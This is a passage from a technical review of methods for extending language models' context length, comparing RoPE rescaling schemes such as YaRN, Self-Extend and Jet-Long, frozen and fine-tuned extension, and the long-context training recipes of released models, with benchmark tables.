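| YaRN | 4.05 | 3.67 | 3.65 | 3.33 | 3.45 |

The last two rows differ only in the multiplier on the scores, but at 32,768 tokens one method fails and the other predicts better than the original model did at 2,048. Returning the slow pairs to angles seen in training was evidently not enough at that length.

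YaRN's falling perplexity doesn't on its own prove that the model uses the whole input. For their main tests, Peng and colleagues cut the documents off at each test length. If they did the same here, the longer inputs contain different text, and the early token curse could also account for part of the fall. The paper's retrieval tests don't answer the question either, because they all use fine-tuned models.

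### The case that rescaling must fail

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, argue that no rescaling can give a model real access to distant text without training on long sequences. Take a pair that completes less than one turn within L. To keep it within its trained angles at length L′, a method has to multiply its speed by some factor $g_r$ such that

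$$g_r\,\theta_r L' \le \theta_r L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_r \le \frac{L}{L'} = \frac{1}{S}$$

Position interpolation and YaRN do this, and NTK-aware scaling nearly does. Earlier research found that heads that attend by position, for example to the previous token, mostly use the fast pairs, while heads that match content mostly use the slow pairs, whose angles change little over long stretches of text. Rescaling therefore alters the content-matching heads but not the positional ones, and the change in angle grows with distance. With S = 4, the slowest pair's angle at 4,000 tokens drops from 26 degrees to 7. Gelberg and colleagues compared one head of each kind in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, using YaRN with S = 2. The positional head's average pattern hardly changed, but the content-matching head shifted much of its attention from some of the needle's tokens to others.

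The inequality is correct, but I don't think failure follows from it.

Past L, the model had not seen the slow pairs' original angles in training, so compressing them disturbs no trained behaviour. With S = 4, the slow pairs give a token 16,000 places back the angles of a token 4,000 places back, so a head that could match content at 4,000 may still do so at 16,000. Under YaRN, however, the fast pairs keep the angles for the true distance, which makes the combination of fast and slow angles new to the model. Only experiments can show how much that matters.

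### YaRN compared with cropping

Gelberg and colleagues compared YaRN, on inputs of up to twice the training length, with a baseline that cropped the input to L tokens. The two behaved almost alike, keeping perplexity steady but failing to retrieve a needle far from the question.

Another test used longer inputs with SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters and L = 2,048. The needle was a seven-digit number in a text made of essays, and scores were averaged over all its possible positions. With YaRN, the model found 48% of needles at twice the training length, 26% at four times and 12% at eight times. If the input were cropped to its last 2,048 tokens, a model that read them perfectly would find 50%, 25% and 12.5%. With NTK-aware scaling, SmolLM found 30%, 14% and 7%, so cropping would have been better.

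They also trained a model with 494 million parameters on 1,024-token sequences and tested it at 2,048 tokens on harder tasks with four needles. When the task was to retrieve one of the four, position interpolation never succeeded, YaRN succeeded in 0.5% of cases, and NTK-aware scaling succeeded in 19%.

### Dynamic YaRN on a model trained at 8,192 tokens

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, got a very different result. As part of a larger study of sparse attention, they trained an ordinary RoPE model with 345 million parameters on 8,192-token sequences, then applied dynamic YaRN without further training. They used three RULER tasks, with 100 examples for each task and length. The last row gives the share of the input that a cropped model would see. The other figures are percentages of correct answers:

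| | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoPE, single needle | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YaRN, single needle | 100 | 99 | 92 | 74 | 44 |
| YaRN, one needle among several | 99 | 93 | 84 | 58 | 39 |
| YaRN, variable tracking | 42 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Last 8,192 tokens as share of input | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |

From 16,384 tokens on, plain RoPE also scored zero on the other two tasks. With YaRN, the model found needles far more often than cropping would allow, even at 16 times its training length. Since the weights were the same in both runs, YaRN's changes to the rotation angles and its multiplier on the attention scores must have made the difference. Rescaling can therefore let a model retrieve distant text without further training.

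The recovery has limits. Variable tracking fell by half at the first step beyond L and had almost vanished by 32,768 tokens.

### What may explain the disagreement

The scaling rule is an unlikely cause. Hu and colleagues vary S with the input length, while Gelberg and colleagues set it by hand for needle tests. If Gelberg and colleagues set S to the ratio of the input length to L, as the definition of S suggests, both rules give the same angles.

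The scoring method probably matters little too. Hu and colleagues checked each token of the answer while supplying the correct tokens before it. An answer passes only if every token is the model's first choice, so the model would also have written any passing answer unaided.

Practice at the task is a more likely explanation. Hu and colleagues turned 5% of the training samples into retrieval exercises in the style of RULER, so their model had many chances to learn to match a question to a needle at any distance up to 8,192 tokens. YaRN maps greater distances onto that range in the slow pairs. SmolLM's developers, by contrast, trained it on a general corpus.

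The models also differ in how much of RoPE the extension disturbs. The number of pairs that fall short of a full turn depends on the training length and the base. All three models have 32 pairs per head, assuming that Hu and colleagues divided their model's 1,024 entries evenly among its 16 heads. YaRN's formula then gives:

| Model | L | Base | Pairs short of a full turn | Pairs YaRN leaves unchanged | YaRN's score at twice L |
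|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 million parameters | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 4 | 0.5% (one of four needles) |
| SmolLM, 360 million | 2,048 | 10,000 | 11 | 9 | 48% (single needle) |
| 345 million parameters | 8,192 | 10,000 | 7 | 13 | 99% (single needle) |

YaRN did best on the model where it had the least to change, but the three models also differ in training data and tasks, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

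The treatment of the middle pairs may also matter. In *MrRoPE*, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep YaRN's three groups and its multiplier but change the transition between the groups. They compare RoPE to a number written in digits, with the fast pairs as the low digits and the slow pairs as the high ones. Extending the range then means enlarging the base of some digits. YaRN does most of this among the faster middle pairs, while their preferred version, MrRoPE-Pro, does most of it among the slower ones. With L = 4,096, d = 128 and S = 4, the pair halfway through the middle group slows down by a factor of about 2.8 under YaRN and 1.4 under MrRoPE-Pro.

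Without fine-tuning, MrRoPE-Pro found more than 85% of the needles in a needle-in-a-haystack test at 128,000 tokens. On RULER, its accuracy held steady up to that length, while YaRN's fell sharply beyond 64,000. Both methods compress the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions equally, so this compression can't be the cause of YaRN's drop.

### Reusing whole-number distances

Interpolation produces fractional distances, which never occur in training. Other methods give distant tokens whole-number positions from the trained range. Self-Extend (2024) keeps the exact positions of nearby tokens and gives each block of more distant tokens a single shared position. Dual Chunk Attention (2024) splits the text into chunks and renumbers positions so that no distance exceeds the trained range.

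Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-Long*, refine Self-Extend by adjusting the size of the blocks to the text. Up to a distance of 2,048 tokens, attention uses ordinary RoPE. For anything farther away, both the query and the key get a new position:

$$f(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{G} \right\rfloor, \qquad G = \left\lceil \frac{N}{L} \right\rceil$$

N is the current length of the text. If L is 32,768 and the text has 100,000 tokens, G is 4, so the token at position 99,999 moves to 24,999 and the one at position 20,000 moves to 5,000. The distance between them shrinks from 79,999 to 19,999, which is within the trained range. Tokens 20,000 to 20,003 now share a position but keep their own keys and values, so the model can still distinguish them by content. For texts of up to 32,768 tokens, G is 1 and the positions don't change.

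As a side effect of the rule, a token 2,048 places back keeps its true distance, while the next one back appears to be only about 512 places away. In practice this does little harm. The exact local window is essential, because accuracy on RULER fell below 5% without it. Any window from 512 to 4,096 tokens gave results within about two points of the best.

Tang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3 8B, which has L = 8,192, using all 13 RULER tasks. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

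| | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic NTK-aware | 28.9 | 19.3 | 11.6 |
| YaRN | 31.9 | 26.2 | 12.2 |
| Dual Chunk Attention | 30.3 | 16.3 | 12.3 |
| Self-Extend | 58.3 | 47.9 | 31.9 |
| Jet-Long | 57.6 | 52.4 | 43.9 |

Both methods with shared positions do far better than YaRN, even though they slow the slowest pairs at long range by a similar factor or more. This is further evidence that retrieval can survive compression of the slow pairs. Keeping distances exact within a local window and making them coarse beyond it seems to preserve much more of what the model learned.

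To test the effect of whole-number distances separately, Tang and colleagues kept the two windows but used YaRN-style interpolation for the distant one. On Qwen3-1.7B (L = 32,768), this lowered average accuracy by 7.0 points at 64,000 tokens and 4.3 points at 128,000. But at 128,000 tokens, interpolation did better on four of the 13 tasks, including the two hardest searches for one needle among many, possibly because shared positions hide the order of tokens within a block.

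On the larger Qwen3-8B, Jet-Long scored 83.2% at 64,000 tokens and 71.0% at 128,000. Its advantage is smaller on questions about retrieved documents, which are closer to ordinary use. Averaged over three Qwen3 models and lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, it scored 51.1% on these questions, compared with 51.0% for Self-Extend and 42.6% for the unmodified models.

With plain RoPE, performance doesn't always collapse as soon as the input exceeds the model's native window. An unmodified Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and a native window of 256,000 tokens scored 67.2% on RULER at twice that length and 26.8% at four times. Jet-Long raised these scores to 72.0% and 64.0%.

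Jet-Long reads long inputs at only 83% to 88% of the speed of FlashAttention-3, a fast standard implementation of attention. It also does nothing about attention dilution, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and its accuracy keeps falling as the text grows.

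## Extension with and without further training: controlled comparisons

Further training on long text usually improves greatly on rescaling alone. The most direct comparison is in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), which used the same base model and, for most methods, the same training text. Llama-2-7B with NTK-aware scaling scored 0.7% on RULER at 32,000 tokens with its original weights, and 59.4% after training on a billion tokens of longer text. But some methods that leave the weights frozen do much better than NTK-aware scaling, and part of the gain from training doesn't require long text.

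### Before and after a few hundred steps

The 2023 papers on position interpolation and YaRN both measured perplexity before and after short training runs. For LLaMA 7B, whose perplexity on books was 7.20 at its training length, Chen and colleagues measured these values with interpolation:

| Input length | No training | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 16.10 | 7.12 | 6.95 |
| 16,384 | 112.13 | 7.05 | 6.83 |

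A thousand steps amount to about 0.5 billion tokens in the first row and 2.1 billion in the second.

After 10,000 steps of training on 8,192-token texts without interpolation, a model with ordinary RoPE could find passkeys only up to 2,560 tokens back. The interpolated models could find them across their full new length, up to 32,768 tokens, after 200 steps. The test was lenient, since a distance counted if the model found at least one passkey in five there and at every shorter distance. Even so, neither interpolation nor training was enough on its own in these experiments.

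Peng and colleagues extended the same model to 32,768 tokens with S = 16. They trained it for 400 steps on books and measured perplexity on mathematical papers and proofs:

| Method | No training | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 100 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | over 10 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | over 10 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.45 | 2.77 |

Further training lowered YaRN's perplexity by a fifth. Both columns use the same documents at the same length, so the difference can't be due to easier text or the early token curse. But neither paper tested whether the rescaled models could retrieve anything before further training.

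### One base model, frozen and trained

Lu and colleagues filled that gap. They started every method from Llama-2-7B, which has L = 4,096, and aimed for 32,768 tokens. The trained versions saw a billion tokens from SlimPajama, an open collection of web pages, books, code and papers, with long documents over-represented. Besides perplexity, needle retrieval and RULER, the tests included LongBench, a set of 16 tasks such as answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. CLEX, one of the trained methods, learns how to adjust RoPE's rotation speeds. The last column is recalculated from the eight LongBench tasks whose inputs average more than 8,000 tokens:

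| | Weights | Perplexity on books | Needle | RULER | LongBench | LongBench, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input cropped to 4,096 | frozen | – | – | – | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| NTK-aware | frozen | 14.52 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 25.5 | 12.9 |
| LM-Infinite | frozen | 6.71 | 23.9 | 12.3 | 25.8 | 17.3 |
| Self-Extend | frozen | 6.11 | 25.8 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| YaRN | trained | 5.93 | 46.7 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 27.1 |
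| Position interpolation | trained | 5.95 | 42.1 | 57.7 | 33.5 | 27.3 |
| CLEX | trained | 5.82 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| NTK-aware | trained | 5.79 | 83.7 | 59.4 | 35.3 | 28.6 |

Perplexity and RULER scores are for 32,000-token inputs. The needle test also includes longer ones, which lowers the scores of trained YaRN and interpolation.

NTK-aware scaling is the only method that Lu and colleagues tested both with and without further training. On RULER, the frozen model fell from 81% at 4,000 tokens to 44% at 8,000 and 15% at 16,000. The trained model scored 87%, 78% and 70% at those lengths. The two models used slightly different rotation angles, because Lu and colleagues looked for the best scale factor for each and chose 15 for the frozen model at 32,000 tokens and 29 for the trained one. This difference can't explain the gap, because raising the frozen model's factor from 15 to 31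 doubled its perplexity on two test books from 20 to 40, while the trained model scored 6.8 with its factor of 29.

Further training might help YaRN less, because YaRN already works better than NTK-aware scaling without it, but the study didn't test YaRN without further training.

Further training did not always help. LongLoRA and Landmark Attention, two trained methods that approximate attention to save computation, scored 3.5% and 13.6% on RULER, well below Self-Extend, which involves no further training. LongLoRA probably did poorly because of the shared training recipe. When Lu and colleagues used the method's original recipe instead, its perplexity on books dropped from 9.89 to 7.32.

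### How close Self-Extend comes

On LongBench as a whole, Self-Extend without further training matches models further trained with YaRN or interpolation. This is weak evidence about long inputs, because the average input has only about 7,400 tokens, and the original model did almost as well when inputs were cropped to 4,096 tokens by removing the middle. The models trained with YaRN, interpolation and NTK-aware scaling also dropped 11 to 15 points on the two code tasks, whose inputs are mostly short, which lowered their averages. On the eight tasks with longer inputs, Self-Extend scores barely higher than cropping, and the trained models score two to three points higher than Self-Extend.

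The gap is wider on RULER. Self-Extend found 83% of needles in the easiest task at 32,000 tokens but scored 2% on variable tracking, where the trained NTK-aware model scored 43%.

Lu and colleagues' settings probably put Self-Extend at a disadvantage. They gave blocks of 64 distant tokens a shared position, which is enough for inputs of almost 200,000 tokens. Blocks of 11 would have been enough for 32,768 tokens. The coarse blocks hurt performance even at 4,096 tokens, where the variable-tracking score fell from 58% with the original model to 9% with Self-Extend. Tang and colleagues, whose Jet-Long adjusts the block size to the text, also found that other fixed settings improved Self-Extend, though Jet-Long still did better on extended inputs.

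A replication on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with L = 2,048, gave the same result for NTK-aware scaling. The frozen model scored 0.1% on RULER at 32,000 tokens, and the trained model scored 32%. Frozen Self-Extend beat trained position interpolation at every length from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. But training had damaged the interpolated model, which scored only 26% at 2,000 tokens, compared with 84% for the original model. This comparison is therefore not fair evidence that zero-shot extension works better.

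### Perplexity as a predictor

Lu and colleagues conclude that perplexity predicts task scores when the base model and data are the same, and they attribute earlier findings to the contrary to uncontrolled comparisons. Their results partly support this. Across the nine extended models in the main comparison, leaving out one trained at 64,000 tokens, the rank correlation between perplexity on books and RULER scores is 0.93. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between failed and working extensions. Trained YaRN and position interpolation differ by only 0.02 in perplexity but by 21 points on RULER.

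The relationship breaks down when the architecture varies. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended each with the same 10 billion tokens of 64,000-token sequences. At 32,000 tokens, the models' scores on HELMET, a benchmark of retrieval, question answering and learning from examples, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The loss at the end of the extension training accounted for only 6% of the variance in these scores. LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant text, agreed closely with both HELMET and RULER.

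Design choices that seem minor caused much of the spread. The worst model shared keys and values among several heads, used sliding windows in most layers, and normalised the length of query and key vectors within each head. More long-context training did not make up for these choices. Bertsch and colleagues repeated the extension on three of the architectures with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens. All three improved with 50 billion, but the worst still scored below Llama 3's architecture after 1 billion.

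### How much of the gain requires long text

Lu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a billion tokens of short text, so their gains may partly reflect additional training of any kind. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) tests the effect of training on short text. Fine-tuning a model with an adjusted RoPE base on instruction examples of at most 4,000 tokens improved its performance on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens but worsened it on longer inputs.

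Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, went further with short training examples. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model built for 32,000 tokens. The task came from BABILong, where the model has to combine three facts scattered through a long text. About 4,000 training examples contained at most 8,000 tokens each. Accuracy in per cent was:

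| | No filler text | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 20.3 | 23.9 | 18.7 |
| Frozen, YaRN | 19.7 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| Trained, plain RoPE | 95.4 | 88.9 | 63.0 |
| Trained, YaRN | 87.2 | 86.2 | 67.2 |
| Trained, randomised YaRN | 89.5 | 93.4 | 83.9 |

The last version adds randomised positions, as in the arithmetic tests of FIRE, but draws them from a range that grows during training.

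The second row is weak evidence that YaRN achieves little without training, though Mehta and colleagues cite it for that claim. The frozen model got only a fifth of the questions right even without filler text, so it couldn't do the task at any length, and better position handling had little to improve. The table does show that a skill learned on short texts can carry over to inputs 16 times as long, especially if training includes large positions.

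A second test, MRCR, is fairer to the frozen model, which already had some ability at the task. The model has to find and repeat a particular earlier reply in a long conversation. On conversations of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, YaRN raised the frozen model's score from 5.6 to 11.4. Training on 60 conversations of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens raised the score to 44.1 with YaRN and 68.8 with randomised YaRN. This fits the idea that practice at retrieval explains much of the disagreement over what YaRN can do without long training.

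Two comparisons of newer models show how much the starting point matters. *LoongRL* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with YaRN scored 69.4% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, four times the length the model was built for. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, raised this to 76.8% and hardly changed the score at 4,000 tokens. The prompts also differed, so training may not account for the whole gain. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its model clearly improved on RULER at long lengths after a dedicated stage of long-context training. Its developers concluded that changing the position encoding alone was not enough. After the training, however, the model also needed a YaRN factor of only 2 instead of 16.

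### Past the new training length

A model trained on longer texts can often read past their length if the scale factor rises with the input length. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 64,000-token texts with a scale factor of 16, and its perplexity rose above 10 at 128,000 tokens. They then trained it for 200 more steps on texts of the same length with a scale factor of 32. Its perplexity was 2.45 at 64,000 tokens and 2.37 at 128,000, and it found 99.4% of passkeys in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

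In Lu and colleagues' study, the models trained with YaRN and interpolation both scored zero on RULER at 64,000 tokens, while the NTK-aware model trained at 32,000 scored 46%. Some of this gap may come from the scaling factor, which Lu and colleagues left at 8 for YaRN and interpolation but raised from 29 to 61 for the NTK-aware model. With the factor still at 29, the NTK-aware model's perplexity on two books at 64,000 tokens would have been 9.1 instead of 6.6.

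An NTK-aware model trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens scored 49% there, only three points more than the one trained at half that length. Both were trained on a billion tokens in total. A model trained on two billion did much better on needle retrieval, so a billion was probably too few for training at the longer length.

### Self-distillation with shifted positions

Larger jumps past the trained length are harder. *Shuffle the Context* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026; not the FIRE group) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 4 billion tokens of books in 64,000-token sequences, using the data and settings from *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). The model scored 57.25 on RULER at the trained length. With YaRN, it scored 42.03 at 128,000 tokens and 23.90 at 256,000.

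Li, Liang and colleagues suspected that ordinary training makes a model rely too much on exact positions. Their remedy, RoPE-perturbed self-distillation, runs each training text through the model twice. The first pass uses normal positions. For the second, the program picks a random cut s and a random gap y of up to L, and moves everything after the cut further away:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} i & i < s \\ i + y & i \ge s \end{cases}$$

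If the cut falls between two tokens 10,000 places apart and the gap is 30,000, the model treats them as 40,000 apart. The text itself stays the same, so its predictions should too. The training loss therefore adds a penalty for any difference between the two passes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \frac{\lambda}{L-s} \sum_{i=s}^{L-1} \text{KL}\left(p_i^{\text{shifted}} \,\middle\|\, p_i^{\text{normal}}\right)$$

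KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. λ is 1 in the main experiments. The penalty adjusts only the shifted pass, so the normal pass serves as the fixed target. A second version rotates the positions instead, so tokens pushed past the end of the range start again at zero.

The group also trained Qwen3-4B on 8 billion tokens in 256,000-token sequences. PoSE, an earlier method, serves as a useful control because here it trains on the same shifted positions but without a teacher. The scores at the trained lengths are for RULER, and those beyond them appear to be as well:

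| | Llama, 64,000 (trained) | Llama, 128,000 | Llama, 256,000 | Qwen, 256,000 (trained) | Qwen, 512,000 | Qwen, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.25 | 42.03 | 23.90 | 67.01 | 58.11 | 45.31 |
| PoSE | 67.47 | 58.21 | 43.18 | 65.48 | 58.00 | 44.62 |
| Self-distillation, gap | 69.29 | 59.43 | 44.74 | 68.10 | 60.73 | 50.41 |
| Self-distillation, rotation | 71.30 | 60.89 | 45.33 | 67.91 | 60.27 | 49.56 |

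On Llama, PoSE alone brings most of the improvement, so the shifted positions matter more than the teacher. On Qwen, PoSE does not help, but self-distillation adds five points at a million tokens. The gap version trains Llama on positions up to 128,000, but the rotated version extrapolates just as well without going beyond 64,000, so exposure to larger distances can't be the whole explanation. A weaker dependence on exact positions, which the method's designers intended, would explain both results.

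The second pass makes each training step take about 1.6 times as long. Standard training for the same total time still performed worse, and scores on short benchmarks were about the same. The gains are uneven. On Llama at 64,000 tokens, the gap version raised the score on one of the harder needle tasks from 31% to 83% but lowered the variable tracking score from 70% to 44%. In a separate test, the model had to identify which of several values for the same key came first, second or last. The gap version raised accuracy from 44% to 59%, while rotation, which disturbs the order of tokens, lowered it to 42%.

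The standard Llama model is a weak example of what long training can do. It missed 23% of the needles in one of RULER's three single-needle tasks, at a length it had trained on. Without further training, Llama 3 8B with Tang and colleagues' Jet-Long scored 57.6% on RULER at 64,000 tokens, about the same as the standard Llama model after training on 4 billion tokens. The prompts and model versions may differ between the two studies, and nobody has tested Jet-Long and the trained models under the same conditions.

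## How released models are trained for long inputs

Most of the research runs described above used a few billion tokens of longer text. Developers of released models often use between 100 billion and 2 trillion, raising the length in stages and slowing RoPE's rotations as they do. Even those who rely on rescaling for the final increase in length, such as the developers of Qwen3, train on longer texts first. Researchers disagree about how much of this training is needed for long inputs. Token counts alone can't answer the question, because the model also learns other things from the same text.

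### Stages and budgets

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, sets out its recipe stage by stage. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and began with 15.1 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192. Its developers then trained it at 32,000, 128,000 and finally 512,000 tokens. Comparable figures appear in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The table gives billions of tokens at each sequence length after the first:

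| | First length | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375B | 8,000 | 1,090 | – | 503 | – | 318 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 4,000 | 1,386 | – | 364 | – | – |
| AliceAI, 80B | 8,000 | 50 | – | 280 | 240 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,000 | 61 | – | 61 | – | – |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 8,000 | – | 100 | – | – | – |

The Ai2 team also lists how many tokens other developers used for long-context training, from less than 20 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 to 800 billion for Llama 3.1 and 840 billion for DeepSeek-V3.1. Models trained on more tokens don't always handle long inputs better. The Apertus models used 225 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 59.9% on RULER at 65,536 tokens, while Olmo 3 7B used 50 billion and scored 68.0%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.9%.

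These budgets overstate what long inputs alone require. AliceAI's 280 billion tokens at 128,000 were used in a reasoning stage that followed the extension to 256,000. Step 3.5 Flash's data also shifted towards code and reasoning during the first trillion tokens at 32,000, and K2-Horizon's later stages include lowering the learning rate, which other developers do during ordinary pretraining. A sequence of 32,000 tokens also doesn't have to contain a document of that length, because developers pack several documents into one sequence. Many mask attention between them so that a token can attend only to its own document. In Olmo 3's extension stage, 34% of the tokens came from documents longer than 8,192 tokens, and about a quarter from documents longer than 32,000.

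DeepSeek-V4 departs from the usual pattern of training mostly on short sequences and extending them late. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training began with sequences of 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and then 1 million. The smaller of the two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used ordinary attention for its first trillion tokens. It switched to sparse attention, where each token attends to only some of the others, at a length of 64,000. If the switch came directly after that first trillion, about 31 of the model's 32 trillion training tokens were in sequences of 64,000 or more. DeepSeek also masks attention between documents in the same sequence, so much of this text may still have been short documents.

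### Slower rotations and untouched layers

When developers lengthen the training sequences, they usually also slow RoPE's rotations, most often by raising the base. K2-Horizon's base started at 500,000, then rose to 1 million at 32,000 tokens and 10 million from 128,000 tokens on. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the slowest pair turns by 1.2 degrees over 8,192 tokens with the original base, and by 3.9 degrees over 512,000 tokens with the final one. Even with the higher base, this pair reaches angles that did not occur in the original training, and the model learns to handle them through further training. A zero-shot method would have to keep the pair within the original range.

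The developers of A.X K2 raised the base from 10,000 to 1 million before training at 32,000 tokens and kept it there for training at 128,000. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), this gave better retrieval in their experiments than interpolation alone. The Ai2 team compared a higher base, position interpolation and YaRN, and got the best results by applying YaRN to only some of the layers.

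In many recent models, only a minority of layers attend to the whole text, while the others use a sliding window of perhaps a thousand tokens. The distances within a window are the same however long the text is, so rescaling positions in those layers cannot help and may do harm. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model extended from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens by rescaling only the layers that attend to the whole text, and traces the idea to Google's Gemma 3.

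Google pretrained Gemma 3 on sequences of 32,000 tokens and then trained the larger versions at 128,000, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It interpolated positions in the full-attention layers by a factor of 8, although the length grew only fourfold. The larger factor did not let Gemma 3 read much past 128,000 tokens, because perplexity worsened rapidly beyond that length. DeepSeek-V3 also used a factor larger than its increase in length, with a YaRN factor of 40 for a 32-fold extension.

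The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's but reports a new encoding, p-RoPE, in the full-attention layers. p-RoPE rotates only the fastest quarter of the pairs. The other three quarters don't rotate, so they carry no position signal and can't reach unfamiliar angles at any length.

### Scores at full length

Qwen3 comes closest to a test of rescaling in widely used models. Alibaba's developers raised the base and trained at 32,000 tokens, with long texts making up about 75% of the data, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). To reach 128,000, they used YaRN with a factor of 4. The table sets the RULER scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) beside those of Gemma and Olmo, in per cent and without step-by-step reasoning:

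| | 4,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235B | 97.7 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 98.4 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 95.1 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | – | 96.8 | – | 96.4 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | – | 91.1 | – | 66.0 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 96.1 | 86.2 | 79.7 | – |

When inputs grow from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the largest Qwen3 model's score drops by fewer than five points and the 4-billion-parameter model's score drops by 22. YaRN does far better here than in most of the zero-shot tests above. This fits the idea that rescaling works when a model has already been trained to retrieve information over long distances, since Qwen3 had trained on a lot of text in sequences close to 32,000 tokens long.

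Training at the target length may not be enough. Google trained Gemma 3 at 128,000 tokens, yet it scored 20 points below Qwen3-32B at that length. Gemma 4, which had similar pretraining, scored almost as well at 128,000 tokens as at 32,000. The change of encoding may have helped, but Google also changed the data and the later stages of training, and the report doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The Olmo scores are for a base model that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The Ai2 team used RULER to choose its recipe and kept HELMET for the final test, on which Olmo 3 32B fell from 52.1 at 8,000 tokens to 43.2 at 65,536.

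Gemma 4 also handles long inputs less well than one would expect from its near-perfect RULER score. On a version of MRCR with eight similar items to choose from, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.4 at 128,000 tokens, even with reasoning switched on.

DeepSeek tested V4 at a million tokens. With maximum reasoning, the larger V4 model scored 83.5 on MRCR and 62.0 on CorpusQA, a set of questions about large document collections that DeepSeek considers closer to real use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 and 71.7 on the same tests. DeepSeek-V4's retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly weaker beyond that, although its training had covered lengths up to a million tokens.

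Without reasoning, the same DeepSeek model scored only 44.7 and 35.6, so these scores also depend heavily on what happens after pretraining. But reasoning lowered the largest Qwen3 model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 90.6 to 86.0, perhaps because RULER's tasks require little reasoning.

### What long text can teach

A short training run can be enough to adapt a model to unfamiliar positions. Chen and colleagues' interpolated models found passkeys across their new length after 200 steps. But a longer text also makes it harder to choose the right token, because attention spreads over more tokens and more irrelevant ones could match the query better than the right one does. If each irrelevant token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, the right token is the best match 96% of the time in a text of 4,000 tokens, but only 28% of the time in a text of 128,000. Training at 4,000 tokens does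 little to reduce these errors because they rarely matter at that length.

Short documents also can't teach a model to use distant evidence. In a document of 4,000 tokens, no prediction depends on anything 20,000 tokens back, so training does nothing to strengthen a head that could carry information that far. Some predictions in long documents do depend on distant text, but not many. *Long Context is Not Long at All* (2024) describes a method that scores documents by how strongly their distant parts depend on one another. Llama 2 models extended to 32,000 tokens with the highest-scoring half of the data consistently beat models trained on a random half, and on some tasks they also beat models trained on all the data.

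The Ai2 team had less success with a similar idea. They used LongPPL's method to find tokens that depend on distant text, then discarded the fifth of documents where such tokens were rarest or most tightly clustered. This worked no better than discarding the texts that a standard compression program shrank most and least. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the other method removed half of the data rather than a fifth, but they suggest that useful long documents are harder to identify than one might expect.

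A more direct remedy is to add tasks that require the searching and combining users ask for, which most long documents lack. The Ai2 team inserted such tasks into scientific papers and other PDFs of 32,000 to 65,000 tokens. A program divided each document into sections and found the most characteristic noun phrases in each. For each phrase, it collected up to eight snippets, and an older Olmo model turned them into a quiz, a debate, a summary or some other text that draws on all of them. The program supplied snippets because the older model couldn't process a whole document. Another kind of task requires the model being trained to state exactly how often certain words occur.

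Training on documents with these exercises gave better RULER scores than training on natural documents alone. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar tasks, since RULER also has a task about frequent words. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model extended to 262,000 tokens in four steps, also using long documents with inserted questions and answers.

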